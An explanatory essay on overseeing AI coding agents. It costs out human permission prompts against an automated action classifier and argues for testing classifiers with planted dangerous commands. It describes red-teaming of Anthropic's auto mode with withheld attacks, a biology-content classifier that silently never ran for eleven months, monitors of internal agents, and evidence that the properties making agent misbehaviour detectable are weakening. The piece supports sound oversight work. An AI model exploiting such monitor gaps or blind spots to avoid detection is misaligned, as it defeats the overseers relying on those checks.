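A second check is useful only to the extent that it catches errors the first one missed. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that an automated reviewer Anthropic tested on past bugs would have caught about a third of those behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers had missed all of those bugs, so this figure helps a company decide whether to add the reviewer. The company would also need to know how often the reviewer flags good code.

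The people and the classifier judged the commands separately. In practice, people might add even less because they would know that a classifier had already approved the command, or they might add more if the project was their own.

Whether it is worth stopping six extra commands depends on how many prompts people must answer to do so. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. The 1,053 dangerous commands would come with about a million safe ones. At five seconds per prompt, people would spend about 1,460 hours answering them all, or roughly 240 hours for each extra command they stopped. If an hour costs $100, that is about $24,000 per command. That could be worth paying to protect a bank's payment system, but it is far too much for a draft web page.

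### Who checks the checker?

Once a classifier approves most actions, people can spend less time judging single actions and more time checking how accurate the classifier is. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which can stop a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people review many outputs to correct the system itself. Measuring a classifier's catch rate is a form of systemic oversight.

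Anthropic has published figures on how it oversees the agents that work inside the company. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that one system checks actions before they happen. In August 2026 it covered more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

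People therefore examine about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts and, on these figures, none of the unflagged ones. Nobody can tell from the figures alone whether that is a sensible use of their time. A low block rate is as ambiguous as the clerk's 20 corrections, and planted errors would again help. A classifier is easier to test than a person because it doesn't get tired or resent the test. If testers planted 500 commands and the classifier caught 89% of them, the margin of error would be under three percentage points.

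The tests have to be new to the developers. When Apollo Research attacked auto mode with synthetic commands, it told Anthropic about some of the successful attacks and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, auto mode caught about half of the withheld attacks, but it also missed about 2% of the attacks it had previously caught. If Apollo had retested with only the attacks it had disclosed, the improvement could have come from memorising them.

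Even an accurate checker is useless where it isn't running. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) describes how one of Anthropic's classifiers, meant to block dangerous biology content, never ran on a system that collected feedback from contractors. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered 133 million conversations. Someone had used a setting meant for internal testing that turned off both the classifier's blocking and its records, so there was no log that could have raised suspicion. When Anthropic later scanned the stored conversations and had people examine 62 of the worst-looking ones, it found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. Sending the system one test message a day that the classifier should have blocked would probably have exposed the fault within a week.

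Outside testers Rein and Kaufman (2026) found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents too, which they describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers use internally. They propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and test specific claims about the monitors, such as that they cover every place where agents run and that they would detect a rogue agent. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

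The results of such tests also go out of date. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute tracked the properties that make it possible to catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. They found that many of these properties were weakening in the newest models, some faster than they had expected. A classifier that caught 89% of dangerous actions by last year's agent may catch a smaller share of the next one's, so someone has to repeat the measurement for each new model.

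### Which decisions should stay with people?

Anthropic still recommends that people carefully review changes to high-stakes systems themselves rather than rely on auto mode. The strongest reason is that the classifier has to infer what the user has agreed to, which the user already knows. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's shared history.

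Anthropic's testers lacked this advantage because they were working on somebody else's project and had no wishes of their own to compare the command with. The owner of a project may therefore catch more than the six extra commands, though she would probably still miss a command disguised as an ordinary step.

Having people review only high-stakes actions also greatly reduces the cost of their attention. If just one command in 50 could do lasting damage, and a rule picked out exactly those, the cost of each extra stop would fall from about $24,000 to about $490, even if people were no more careful than the testers were. They could probably be more careful, because someone who used to answer 100 prompts a day would answer only two and could spend several minutes on each. A company could check whether reviewers take that time by planting a false prompt among the real ones every few weeks.
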